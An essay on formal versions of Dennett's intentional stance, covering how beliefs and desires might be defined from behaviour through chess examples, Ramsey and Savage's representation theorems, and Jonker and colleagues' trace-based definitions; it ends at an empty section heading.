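# Defining Beliefs and Desires from Behaviour Alone: Formal Versions of the Intentional Stance

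## The intentional stance and what a formal version must supply

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do. An observer assumes that the system has certain beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, works out which action would be rational, and predicts that action. Daniel Dennett set out the method for people, animals and machines in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the beliefs and desires are real. A narrower question is whether we can state exactly when an observer may attribute a given belief or desire to a system, referring only to the system's inputs and outputs. An exact statement might also have to posit goals inside the system.

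Dennett hoped to make the notions of belief and desire exact in the way that Church's thesis makes the notion of an effective procedure exact, as Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. The thesis, proposed by the logician Alonzo Church, identifies the loose notion of an effective procedure (a method one can follow mechanically) with a precise class of functions, those that a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove the thesis, since one of the two notions is informal, but it is generally accepted because the exact notion can be used in place of the vague one. Dennett regarded the theory that would do the same for belief and desire as still at an early stage.

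### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett's running example is a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent takes the machine's physical state, applies the laws of nature, and follows the energy through the circuits to work out its reply. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns, as when the opponent predicts that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. The design stance ignores what the machine is made of. The opponent reads the program, assumes that every part works as designed, and computes the reply the program will give. In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

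The opponent of a chess computer can still predict its move by working out the best move and expecting the machine to play it. This is the intentional stance. Besides assuming that the machine works as designed, it assumes that the design is good. The prediction depends on the goals the observer attributes to the machine (checkmate, winning pieces, defence, each with some weight), the constraints set by the rules and the position, and the information the observer thinks the machine has. A change in any of these may change the predicted move. For example, an opponent who believes the computer has information that he can't see four moves ahead should expect different play from one who doesn't believe this.

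A decade later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turned this into a general method. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The beliefs it ought to have are the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie from a source the believer had good reason to trust. People's desires start from a familiar list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and extend to whatever they believe to be a means to those ends. The observer first assumes perfect rationality, then revises that assumption downward when the predictions fail.

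The intentional stance is easy to apply to a chess computer, which has the position and the rules and whose goal is to win. Applying it seldom yields a single move. Dennett estimates that a typical position offers very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with any merit, so the stance mostly serves to rule out bad moves.

The intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour without examining its internals. Dennett allowed that anyone uneasy about a computer's "beliefs" could call them "Intentional whatnots" and get the same predictions. He also argued that because an intentional prediction doesn't depend on any particular account of the system's design, its success cannot confirm one. For example, someone who beats a computer at a game by treating it as wanting to win has not learned whether it contains a state that represents winning.

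### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But although the rival program contained explicit representations, nothing in it amounted to "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986) quotes the story in *Inexplicit Information* and finds several ways such a program might work, which differ far more than an opponent could tell from its play.

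Cummins describes one version of the chess program that he thinks is too boring to be what Dennett meant. In this version, a rule tells the program to construct the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece whenever certain circumstances hold. Those circumstances arise early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, so the program writes down the goal "deploy the queen" as it runs, although no programmer typed it.

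Another version considers the pieces in order, lowest-rated first, and moves on to a higher-rated piece only if it has found no acceptable move. Its scoring routine was designed for the middle game and endgame, and it favours aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the lesser pieces' moves and reaches the queen much too soon. A cruder program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and executes it without representing it, roughly as a rubber band executes "if pulled, stretch". In Cummins's oddest case, the program has some poor tactics for seizing the centre. Good opponents frustrate them, and the program can then protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Nothing in that program concerns early queen moves, and Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of getting the queen out early, it is the opponent.

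"It wants its queen out early" can therefore carry claims of three different strengths:

1. The system behaves as if it had the goal. All four programs do.
2. Some internal state plays the goal's role, in that it steers the system towards early queen moves and belongs in any explanation of them. The executed instruction qualifies. The program with the bad scoring routine qualifies less cleanly, because the steering comes from the search order and the scoring together. The program whose opponents drive its queen out does not qualify.
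3. The system contains a distinct item that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour: an internal goal structure. Only the program that writes "deploy the queen" into its memory has one.

Dennett's readers disagree about which of these he meant. Cummins allows that Dennett might have meant only the first but takes him to mean something like the second, and objects that executing a rule is not believing it. For Cummins, a belief must be represented in the system, serve as a premise in its reasoning and be open to correction by evidence. Stich reads Dennett as making no claim about the program, and illustrates this with Dennett's own example of two robots built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes model Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally gives the same outputs for the same inputs by a quite different computation. Whatever beliefs and desires an observer attributes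 to Mary will predict the actions of both robots equally well. Stich's reading fits the texts better, and it implies that the intentional stance needs only the as-if claim.

The as-if claim still has content. In *True Believers* Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, an idea Dennett developed in a later paper, "Real Patterns". He treated whether the brain contains a matching pattern of stored beliefs as a separate empirical question, and leaned towards yes. His reason was that adding ten percent more inputs or possible movements tends to multiply the internal complexity of a designed system by orders of magnitude. The brain handles this complexity while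 staying finite and fast, so it presumably uses some compact and extendable scheme of representation. This argument requires a limit on the system's size as well as evidence from behaviour.

### Games played and games not played

"Behaviour" is also ambiguous. It can mean a trace, which is a record of a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y* over time, or a policy, which is the full rule for how the system would respond to any inputs. A trace is a finite list *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ. A policy π gives a probability π(*y*ₙ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₙ) to each possible next output after each possible history, including histories that never happened.

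Even in chess, the games a machine has played show only a small part of how it would play. White has twenty legal first moves, so a single game shows the machine's reply to one and leaves nineteen unknown. Suppose the machine has brought its queen out early in all ten of its games, each against a strong opponent who harassed its knights. It might do so against anybody, or only under those conditions. To find out, we would have to play it differently, for example by leaving its knights alone.

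Dennett used the same kind of test against the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws linking stimuli to bodily responses that didn't mention belief or desire. In Dennett's example, a mouse is trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and then the bar is moved an inch further away. If the mouse had learned a fixed series of movements, it would stop after four steps and jab at empty air. Nobody expects that, but the training record alone fits the jab and a fifth step equally well.

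Bennett (1991) makes the general point in *How to read minds in behavior* that an observer who has seen only one episode can interpret it only by guessing what would happen on other occasions. His example is an animal that cries out whenever a black patch appears in a clear sky. This may be a reflex, or the animal may want its group to be safe and think that a predator is near. Varying the stimulus helps to distinguish these explanations. If dozens of different sights and smells produce the cry, and they share only the fact that each is evidence of a predator, then "it thinks there is a predator nearby" is the simplest description that covers them all. Bennett takes this to justify attributing the belief.

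On this view, to attribute beliefs and desires to a system is to make a claim about its policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. Even a machine that looked up every reply in a gigantic table would have a policy. The evidence for such a claim is always a trace, a record of what the system actually did. A definition based on policies can be exact, but nobody will ever observe enough behaviour to apply it with certainty. One based on traces is easier to check but leaves open what the system would have done next.

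### Why belief and desire come as a pair

Beliefs cannot be defined by behaviour one at a time, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what that person wants. Earlier philosophers had hoped to define mental states this way. A belief that it is raining, for instance, would be a disposition to take shelter, reach for an umbrella and so on. Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. If he is asked whether he believes that, his "yes" is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Peter Geach had raised this sort of objection in 1957 against Gilbert Ryle, who analysed much talk about the mind as talk about what people are disposed to do.

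Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), examined some ways round the problem and found that each relied on the notion of belief. One started from language, using Rudolf Carnap's suggestion that the meaning of a word for a speaker is, roughly, the condition an object must fulfil before the speaker will apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and says "Hund". By Carnap's definition, the fox fulfils the condition for "Hund". Counting only what Karl usually says doesn't help, because if this is the only fox he ever meets, foxes fail the condition for his word "Fuchs". The obvious repair is to say that Karl applies "Hund" to what he *believes* to be a dog, but this makes the definition of belief circular.

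Another attempt to avoid the problem started from signs. It counted a bell as a sign of food to a dog if the bell affected the dog as food would. Chisholm asks how similar the effects must be. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all of them cause neural activity. But if the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog eats it.

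The chess program's early queen move fits more than one pair of beliefs and desires. It is rational if the program wants to win and believes that early queen attacks succeed, but it is equally rational if the program wants to lose and believes, correctly, that they fail. An observer cannot infer either the belief or the desire from the move alone, so they have to attribute both together and test the pair.

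When we test beliefs and desires in pairs, we can always rescue a mistake about one by adjusting the other. Bennett's example is an animal that screams because it wants to eat the eagle overhead and thinks the scream will make the eagle drop dead. He uses two checks to rule out such explanations. Beliefs must depend on what the animal's senses could have picked up from its surroundings, and basic desires must stay fairly constant unless something known has changed, as when a hungry animal has just gorged itself. Dennett's check is broader. He holds that people and animals, in general and over the long run, have the beliefs and desires they ought to have because of natural selection.

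These restraints are sensible, but they rely on facts about evolution, bodily needs and designers' purposes. A definition that mentions only inputs and outputs cannot use these facts. It needs other restraints that are equally strict, or it must explicitly include the extra facts.

### Four requirements

A formal version must first describe the behaviour. The observer specifies which inputs and outputs to record, and whether the definition applies to traces or to policies. Sally's response delays and errors may not match Mary's, for example, so Sally counts as behaving like Mary if the observer records only actions, but not if the record includes timing. The description must also not presuppose the beliefs and desires being defined. In chess, "the program attacked the knight" attributes a purpose to the move, whereas a list of squares does not.

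**A test for acceptable attributions.** A formal version must specify which pairs of beliefs and desires can be attributed to a system given its behaviour. The natural choice is the pairs that make the behaviour rational, but real systems make mistakes. Dennett scorned setting an official level of permitted error, comparing it to a chess rule that makes any game legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. Still, an exact definition must either require perfect rationality, which would exclude every actual person, or set a threshold for error and justify it.

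A formal version of the intentional stance needs a rule for how attributed beliefs change over time. In chess, for example, when the opponent moves a bishop, the attributed beliefs about the position have to change. Without a rule, an observer could save any attribution by rewriting the beliefs after every move. Dennett reports a suggestion by John Vickers that each system has a set *T* of transformations that take its beliefs into further beliefs. *T* would contain every valid inference if the system were perfectly rational, and it cannot be empty if the system has any beliefs. Dennett saw no principled way to choose a set between these extremes. Desires need a rule too, even if the rule is only that they stay the same.

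A formal version must supply a way to choose among the attributions that pass the test, because the test alone is too weak. Dennett illustrates this with a lectern. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. It should then stay where it is, and it does. Dennett rejects the attribution because it yields no new prediction. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. On Dennett's account, to believe something is for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour, so a formal version has to define a measure of predictiveness. It also has to deal with indeterminacy, where several incompatible attributions fit the same behaviour. Dennett accepts that two rival schemes might do about equally well, and better than any others anyone can devise, and he does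 not think that something hidden in the head must then make one of them right.

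## Deriving beliefs and desires from choices

An observer who sees one early queen move cannot separate what the program believes from what it wants. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931 after his death, describes a way to separate them by comparing many choices. It assumes that a person believes each proposition to some degree between 0 and 1, gives each outcome a utility that measures how much they want it, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how strongly the person believes each will come about. Under these assumptions, we can work out the person's degrees of belief and utilities if we can offer them enough choices.

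### Ramsey's coin

A chess player whose opponent has offered a draw can accept it or play on with an attack that will either win or lose the game. We could infer something from his choice about how strongly he believes the attack will succeed if we knew how much he values a draw compared with a win, but we don't know that either.

Ramsey starts with a proposition the player doesn't care about, for instance that a coin tossed in the next room lands heads. He called such a proposition ethically neutral. The phrase has nothing to do with morals. It means that two worlds differing only in how the coin lands are equally good in the player's eyes. We offer him "a win if heads, a loss if tails" or "a loss if heads, a win if tails". If he prefers winning to losing and still doesn't mind which gamble he gets, then his degree of belief in heads, *b*, satisfies

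*b* · u(win) + (1 − *b*) · u(loss) = *b* · u(loss) + (1 − *b*) · u(win),

which holds only when *b* = ½. We now have one belief without knowing any utilities, and this is the step that breaks into the circle of belief and desire. It depends on the coin being neutral. If a win were worth 20 to him with heads but only 10 with tails, and a loss nothing either way, he would be indifferent between the gambles when he believed in heads to degree ⅓.

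We can then use the coin to build a utility scale. We set a loss at 0 and a win at 10, which is as arbitrary as the fixed points on a thermometer. Suppose the player also cares about prize money, so that there are many outcomes between a loss and a win. If he finds one of them, perhaps a draw with a fine, exactly as good as "a win if heads, a loss if tails", its utility is halfway, at 5. An outcome he finds as good as a coin toss between that one and a win has a utility of 7.5, and further halving gives outcomes at 6.25, 6.875 and 7.1875. The player likes a plain draw better than the outcome at 6.875 and less than the one at 7.1875, and more halving narrows the draw's utility to 7. Ramsey's axioms guarantee that there are always enough outcomes to fill the gaps, which is a large assumption about any real person.

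Now we can measure his belief in the attack. Call the proposition that it works *p*, and let *A* be a win, *B* a draw and *C* a loss. If he is indifferent between *B* for sure and "*A* if *p*, *C* if not", then u(*B*) = *b*(*p*) · u(*A*) + (1 − *b*(*p*)) · u(*C*), and rearranging gives

*b*(*p*) = (u(*B*) − u(*C*)) / (u(*A*) − u(*C*)).

With utilities of 10, 7 and 0, this fraction is 7/10, so he believes to degree 0.7 that the attack will work. The result doesn't depend on the zero point and unit chosen for the utility scale. If we triple every utility and add 5, we get 35, 26 and 5, and the fraction is 21/30, which is still 0.7.

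Philosophers have often doubted the first step. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, thinks there are good reasons to suppose that no proposition is ethically neutral, and proves several Ramsey-style theorems that don't need one. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey himself dropped the psychological reading of the numbers and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

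### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a set of states, which are ways the world might be (the attack is sound, the attack is unsound), and a set of consequences (win, draw, loss). An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Playing on is the act that gives a win in the first state and a loss in the second. Savage assumed that the agent has preferences over all such functions and that these preferences satisfy certain axioms. The preferences must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act the agent prefers. And if the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the prize must not reverse this, so we can take the agent to think the first event more probable.

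Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his full list of axioms has preferences that match exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The agent likes act *f* at least as well as act *g* if and only if

Σ P(*s*) · u(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ P(*s*) · u(*g*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*. (Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states, so an integral replaces the sum.) A proof that preferences meeting certain conditions fit expected utility in this way is a representation theorem. It seems to give Dennett what he lacked, namely a test for an acceptable pair of beliefs and desires and a guarantee that only one pair passes.

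The theorem requires preferences about some very odd acts, such as the constant act that brings a win whether or not the attack is sound. If a consequence is described as finely as "a win because my attack was sound", no act could bring it about when the attack is unsound. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, replies that the problem depends on how many distinctions the agent cares about. A chess program that cares only about winning, drawing and losing has three consequences, and constant acts over three consequences are not so hard to imagine. Later theorems also use weaker assumptions than Savage's.

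Richard Jeffrey did without the three separate lists. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), belief and desire both attach to propositions, and an act is a proposition the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition holds. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. It requires no constant acts, but its uniqueness claim is weaker, because some changes to the probabilities can be offset by changes to the desirabilities. Suppose an agent gives *p* and its negation a probability of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, and finds nothing better than *p* or worse than its negation. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with desirabilities of 0.625 and −2.5 can produce the same ranking of every proposition. This freedom to change the probabilities disappears only when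 desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Ascribing a decision criterion as well

The computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz adapted the method to machines in *Modeling Agents as Qualitative Decision Makers* (1997). Their models don't use numerical probabilities. A machine's belief is the set of situations it treats as possible, its goals are values assigned to outcomes, and a decision criterion selects an action based on both. Maximin, for example, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The observer records what the machine does and searches for a combination of beliefs, values and criterion under which every recorded action is the right one. Some machines fit no such model, and Brafman and Tennenholtz worked out conditions under which one exists.

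A small example shows how the assumed decision criterion affects which beliefs an observer infers. A delivery robot can take a short corridor, which takes two minutes if clear and seven if blocked, or a long one, which always takes five. The observer assumes the robot wants to save time and sees it take the long corridor. Under maximin, the robot must consider a blockage possible, because only then does the long corridor have the better worst case, five minutes rather than seven. It may or may not also consider a clear corridor possible. Now suppose the robot instead minimises its greatest regret, the most time it could waste compared with taking the faster route. If it thought the short corridor could be either clear or blocked, it would take that corridor, which could waste at most two minutes, while the long one could waste three. Since it took the long one, it must be sure that the short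 corridor is blocked.

The same action is therefore evidence of caution if the machine uses one decision criterion and of a firm belief if it uses another. Brafman and Tennenholtz use background knowledge about the machine to rule out some models, and they propose ways to choose among the rest. Ramsey and Savage had avoided the problem by assuming a single criterion, expected utility.

### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

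Savage's uniqueness result also assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without this assumption, we can change an agent's beliefs without changing any of its choices, as long as we adjust its utilities to match. Suppose the chess player now believes with probability 0.5 that his attack works. We can change his beliefs to 0.8 that it works and 0.2 that it fails if we multiply his utilities by 0.625 in the state where it works and by 2.5 where it fails.

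| Attribution | Option | Utility if attack works | Utility if attack fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 | Play on | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 | Take the draw | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Beliefs 0.8 and 0.2 | Play on | 6.25 | 0 | 5 |
| Beliefs 0.8 and 0.2 | Take the draw | 4.375 | 17.5 | 7 |

The expected utilities stay the same because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. Multiplying the utilities in each state *s* by P(*s*)/P′(*s*) also preserves the expected utility of any other act we might add to the table, for any new probabilities P′ that give some weight to the same states. We therefore cannot tell the two attributions apart from any choice between acts. In the first, the player doubts his attack. In the second, he is fairly confident in it but takes the draw because he cares far more about the result in the case where it fails.

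Utilities that depend on the state are common, even if the second player is a little strange. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and many people would value a sum of money differently if they were seriously ill. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that people arguably have utilities like these, and that the standard theorems cannot represent such people correctly. Someone who maximises expected utility could satisfy all the axioms and still have different beliefs from the ones the theorem assigns.

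One possible repair is to include the state in the description of each consequence, so that "a draw when the attack would have failed" and "a draw when it would have worked" are different consequences that can have different utilities. But each consequence can then occur in only one state, which rules out the constant acts that Savage's proof relies on, since a constant act has the same consequence in every state.

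Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that we can keep the utilities fixed and change the beliefs, if we also change the rule that connects beliefs to choices. If we replace each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, beliefs run from 1 to 10. The player whose belief that the attack would succeed was 0.7 now believes it to degree 7.3, and believes that it will fail to degree 3.7. These numbers violate the laws of probability, because the beliefs in a proposition and its negation add up to 11, while certainty is only 10. But if he weights each utility by *b* − 1 instead of *p*, playing on scores 10 × 6.3 = 63, and a certain draw scores 7 × 9 = 63. He is still indifferent, and all his other choices stay the same too.

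The same trick works with rescalings that, unlike a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, distort the scale. We could square every probability, so that 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09, and have the player take square roots before he weighs his options. If there is any fact about how confident he is, beyond the part his confidence plays in choice, we can't tell from his choices which of these scales is right. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise argues that nothing in the theorems requires the probabilities we construct from a person's preferences to match that person's degrees of belief. We single out Savage's P by first deciding to describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities don't vary with the state.

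### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg argue that someone can be represented as having beliefs they do not have, just as a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller. Their main case is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he prefers and carries out a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match what he believes and wants.

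I don't want to lean on this case too heavily.

This is a problem for the view that the numbers describe a state inside Holmes. The weaker as-if reading of the intentional stance is unaffected, because Holmes behaves exactly as he did before the blow, so the old attribution predicts his behaviour just as well.

Their other argument does apply to the as-if reading. Anyone who wants to define belief through a representation theorem has to explain how the theorem's numbers relate to actual people, and Meacham and Weisberg think every explanation fails. If the explanation is that people in fact satisfy the axioms, it is false. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2285 for a computer instead of $2295. The French economist Maurice Allais found a more famous violation. People often prefer one million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance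 of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires 0.11 · u(one million) to be greater than 0.1 · u(five million) + 0.01 · u(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller.

If utility includes everything that influences people's choices, even the thrill of a bargain and the dread of missing a sure thing, then it is only what remains of preference once we have taken out belief, and the claim that people maximise it has no content. It also doesn't help Meacham and Weisberg's opponents to say that people approximately satisfy the axioms, because other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict human choices better at the same level of abstraction.

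The remaining option is to stipulate that "belief" and "utility" mean whatever the theorem assigns. Dennett hoped for such a replacement. Meacham and Weisberg judge it by Carnap's four tests of whether it is simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. They grant that it is simple and precise. But people who violate the axioms would have no beliefs, and those who satisfy them could never choose irrationally, since having beliefs would already involve maximising expected utility. This seems to fail as an account of human belief. The objection is weaker for a machine built to maximise an expected score.

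### From behaviour to preferences

Ramsey and Savage start from preferences, which are not themselves behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. In his example, Romeo could have eloped with Juliet but takes poison because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping.

Ramsey's method also requires knowing when a player is indifferent between two options. A single choice can't show this, because a player who takes the draw may prefer it or may be indifferent. The usual remedy is to add a small bonus to one option and then to the other, and see whether the player picks the option with the bonus each time. Beliefs pose a harder problem. Elliott's paper on radical interpretation (the project of working out someone's beliefs and desires from physical facts alone) distinguishes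 two questions that people conflate when they talk about "what the agent would choose": what the agent would do if its evidence were different, and what it would do if its options were different. The theorems require answers to the second question for a great many pairs of options.

A policy contains answers to the first, since a system's inputs are its evidence. Suppose a chess program ranks four moves in a position and always plays the one it ranks highest. To learn from its play which move it ranks second, we have to remove its top choice. An opponent can do this only by changing the position, which may also change how good the other moves are. Elliott makes the general point that to learn which of two lesser options an agent prefers, we would have to give it evidence that it will take one of those two, and of nothing else, but sensory input is never that exact.

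We cannot always infer an agent's current beliefs from what it would choose if its better options were missing. Elliott, who credits Hausman with a similar argument, imagines an agent that ranks a hundred options and then has only the 83rd and 84th left. If its beliefs stayed the same, it would still try for the first. So it must have learned that the others are gone, and a world where that is true would usually be so unlike the actual one that many of its other beliefs would change too. Its choice would reflect those new beliefs. Elliott allows that small restrictions do little harm, but a representation theorem requires large ones.

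An observer can reduce this problem by choosing how to draw the interface. If a chess program receives a list of permitted moves as part of its input, we can remove the best move from the list, and the policy then includes the choices we wanted. But this requires an assumption about the program's beliefs, namely that it accepts the list as accurate and infers nothing else from it.

### Constraints without a definition

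Defenders of the theorems can accept most of this and claim less for them. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality* (2015), Elliott argued that the theorems help to characterise degrees of belief and utilities, at least largely through their connection with preferences. In his 2021 paper, he denied that we can use them to derive beliefs from choices. The two positions are compatible because preferences are mental states. Someone could still use the theorems to explain some mental states in terms of others, or to understand how beliefs, values and preferences are related.

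On this view, a theorem limits which attributions can go together. Give the chess player utilities of 10, 7 and 0 again. If we also attribute a belief of 0.9 that his attack will work, playing on has an expected utility of 9, and we should expect him to refuse the draw. If he accepts it, we have to lower the belief to 0.7 or below, raise the utility of the draw to at least 9, or conclude that he isn't maximising expected utility. We can't tell which from his choice alone, but it would help to know from his earlier games that he hates losing, or from the position that the attack looks unsound.

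The axioms needn't be as strict as Savage's either. Elliott has proved a theorem for agents who are often irrational, have incoherent degrees of belief and limited powers of representation, and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. This partly answers Meacham and Weisberg's complaint that the theorems apply to nobody, but not the complaint that a representation may fail to match what is in the agent's head. In a November 2025 talk, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott rejected the view that probabilities are only constructions for describing patterns in preferences, and argued that they represent a real psychological quantity.

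An observer therefore needs more than behaviour to decide whether the player doubts his attack or is confident but dreads its failure. David Lewis, whose theory of interpretation Elliott largely accepts, would apply a form of the principle of charity and favour the attitudes that are reasonable for someone who has lived the player's life. Researchers who infer a machine's reward from its behaviour usually take its environment as known, which settles the beliefs in advance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) instead attribute the goal and the believed environment together, and accept that many attributions will fit the same system.

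## Defining belief, desire and intention by interaction history

Ramsey and Savage needed to know how an agent would choose among a great many options, most of which nobody will ever offer it. Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, start from a set of traces, which an observer can actually have. For belief, desire and intention, they each set conditions that a statement about those traces must meet. A statement that meets them is an external representation of the belief, desire or intention, and the system need not contain anything that corresponds to it.

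They avoid defining beliefs and desires in terms of each other by defining beliefs first, from inputs alone. They then define intentions from beliefs and actions, and desires from beliefs and intentions.

### A language for traces

Jonker and colleagues write the conditions in the Temporal Trace Language, a form of predicate logic for stating what holds at each moment. Time runs in steps numbered from 0. At each step the inputs are observations (the system sees that it is raining) and messages (someone tells it so). The outputs are actions, messages to others, and decisions to check something. The observer works with a set of traces, which they compare to what a biologist learns by studying an animal repeatedly in different circumstances.

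The language can also compare one trace with another. For example, "exercise improves skill" compares two possible histories of the same agent, one with more practice than the other, and standard temporal logics cannot express it. Jonker and colleagues admit that their three definitions make little use of this ability to compare traces. The definitions do rely on past statements, which are statements about a time *t* that refer only to *t* and earlier times. An observer can therefore check them at *t* without waiting for later events.

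### The three definitions

A system believes *p* at time *t* if it received *p* as input at some time up to *t* and has not received the opposite since. An animal that sees a screen go up and then turns away still believes the screen is up, until it sees or hears otherwise. This definition determines a unique set of beliefs at each moment, so the observer has no choice about which beliefs to attribute. Savage had to assume a good deal about utilities to get that kind of uniqueness. Here it comes from leaving behaviour out of the definition, so a chess program that receives its opponent's move and ignores it still believes that the move took place.

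An intention concerns an action *A* and an opportunity *α*. A statement *I*(*t*) represents the intention to do *A* if it meets two conditions in every trace:

- Sufficiency: if *I*(*t*) is true and the system believes *α* at *t*, then it does *A* at some time *t*′ ≥ *t*.
- Necessity: if the system does *A* at *t*′, then at some time *t* ≤ *t*′ the statement *I*(*t*) was true and the system believed *α*.

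So a system that intends to do something does it once it believes it has the chance, and it does nothing it didn't intend.

These conditions allow *I*(*t*) to be a statement about the future. "The animal will eat at *t* or later" always meets the first condition, and it meets the second as long as the animal believed, before each meal, that it had the opportunity to eat. But nobody could use it to predict a meal. The useful candidates are statements about past inputs, which Jonker and colleagues call historical intention statements.

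Desires relate to intentions as intentions relate to actions, except that an additional reason *ρ* takes the place of the opportunity. If the desire statement is true and the system believes *ρ*, the intention follows, and a desire and a believed reason precede every intention. Jonker and colleagues add the reason so that a desire doesn't lead to every action relevant to it, including actions that would undo each other.

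### An animal, some food and a screen

Jonker and colleagues illustrate the definitions with four traces of an animal that sometimes sees food and sometimes has a screen in its way. Each trace runs from time 0 to time 5. If a time is missing from the food column, the animal sees that there is no food at that time. The screen column works the same way.

| Trace | Sees food at | Sees the screen at | Eats at |
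|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | never |
| 4 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 5 |

The action is eating and the opportunity is the absence of the screen. The published intention statement is true at *t* if the animal sees food at *t*, saw no food at some earlier time, and saw food at some time before that. Informally, if the animal sees food and has learned that food can disappear, it intends to eat.

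In trace 1 the food is there at time 0, gone at 1 and back from 2 onwards, so the statement is true from 2 to 5. The screen is in the way at 2, so intention and believed opportunity first coincide at 3, and the animal eats at 4 and 5. In trace 2 the food returns and the screen goes at 3, and the animal eats at 5. In trace 4 the animal has the intention from 2, but the screen doesn't go until 4, and the animal eats at 5. In trace 3 the animal never sees food disappear, and it doesn't eat even though it has food in front of it and no screen for three steps. The animal therefore never eats without first having an intention and a believed opportunity, so the statement passes.

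The statement passes if the action may come at the same moment as the intention, as the formulas appear to allow. In their prose, however, Jonker and colleagues describe the action as coming later. On that reading, the statement fails at time 5 in traces 1, 2 and 4, because the record stops while the animal still has the intention and the opportunity. This is a minor problem that a longer record might remove.

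The desire statement has a worse problem. It is true at *t* if the animal sees no food at *t* but saw some earlier, so the animal desires food that is no longer there. The additional reason is that food is present. The desire statement is true only at time 1 in traces 1 and 4, and at time 2 in trace 2. At each of those moments the animal has just seen that there is no food, which cancels its belief that there is, so the desire and the believed reason never occur together. The sufficiency condition is met only because it never applies. The necessity condition fails in all three traces where the animal has an intention, since none of those intentions has a desire and a believed reason before it. More traces wouldn't help, because seeing that there is no food always cancels the belief that there is. Jonker and colleagues call the statement adequate, but it isn't adequate by their own formulas.

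The example is easy to fix. One way is to let the desire last up to and including the moment the animal sees food again. Desire and reason then coincide exactly when the intention begins, which works as long as an intention may arise at the same moment as its desire. The other way is to keep the desire statement and change the reason to the *absence* of food. This works whether or not an intention may arise at the same moment as its desire, although "there is nothing to eat" is an odd reason for forming an intention to eat. The error is therefore in the example, not in the definition of desire, but it is telling that a psychologically absurd reason meets the formal conditions more easily than a sensible one.

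### An employee who avoids last-minute tasks

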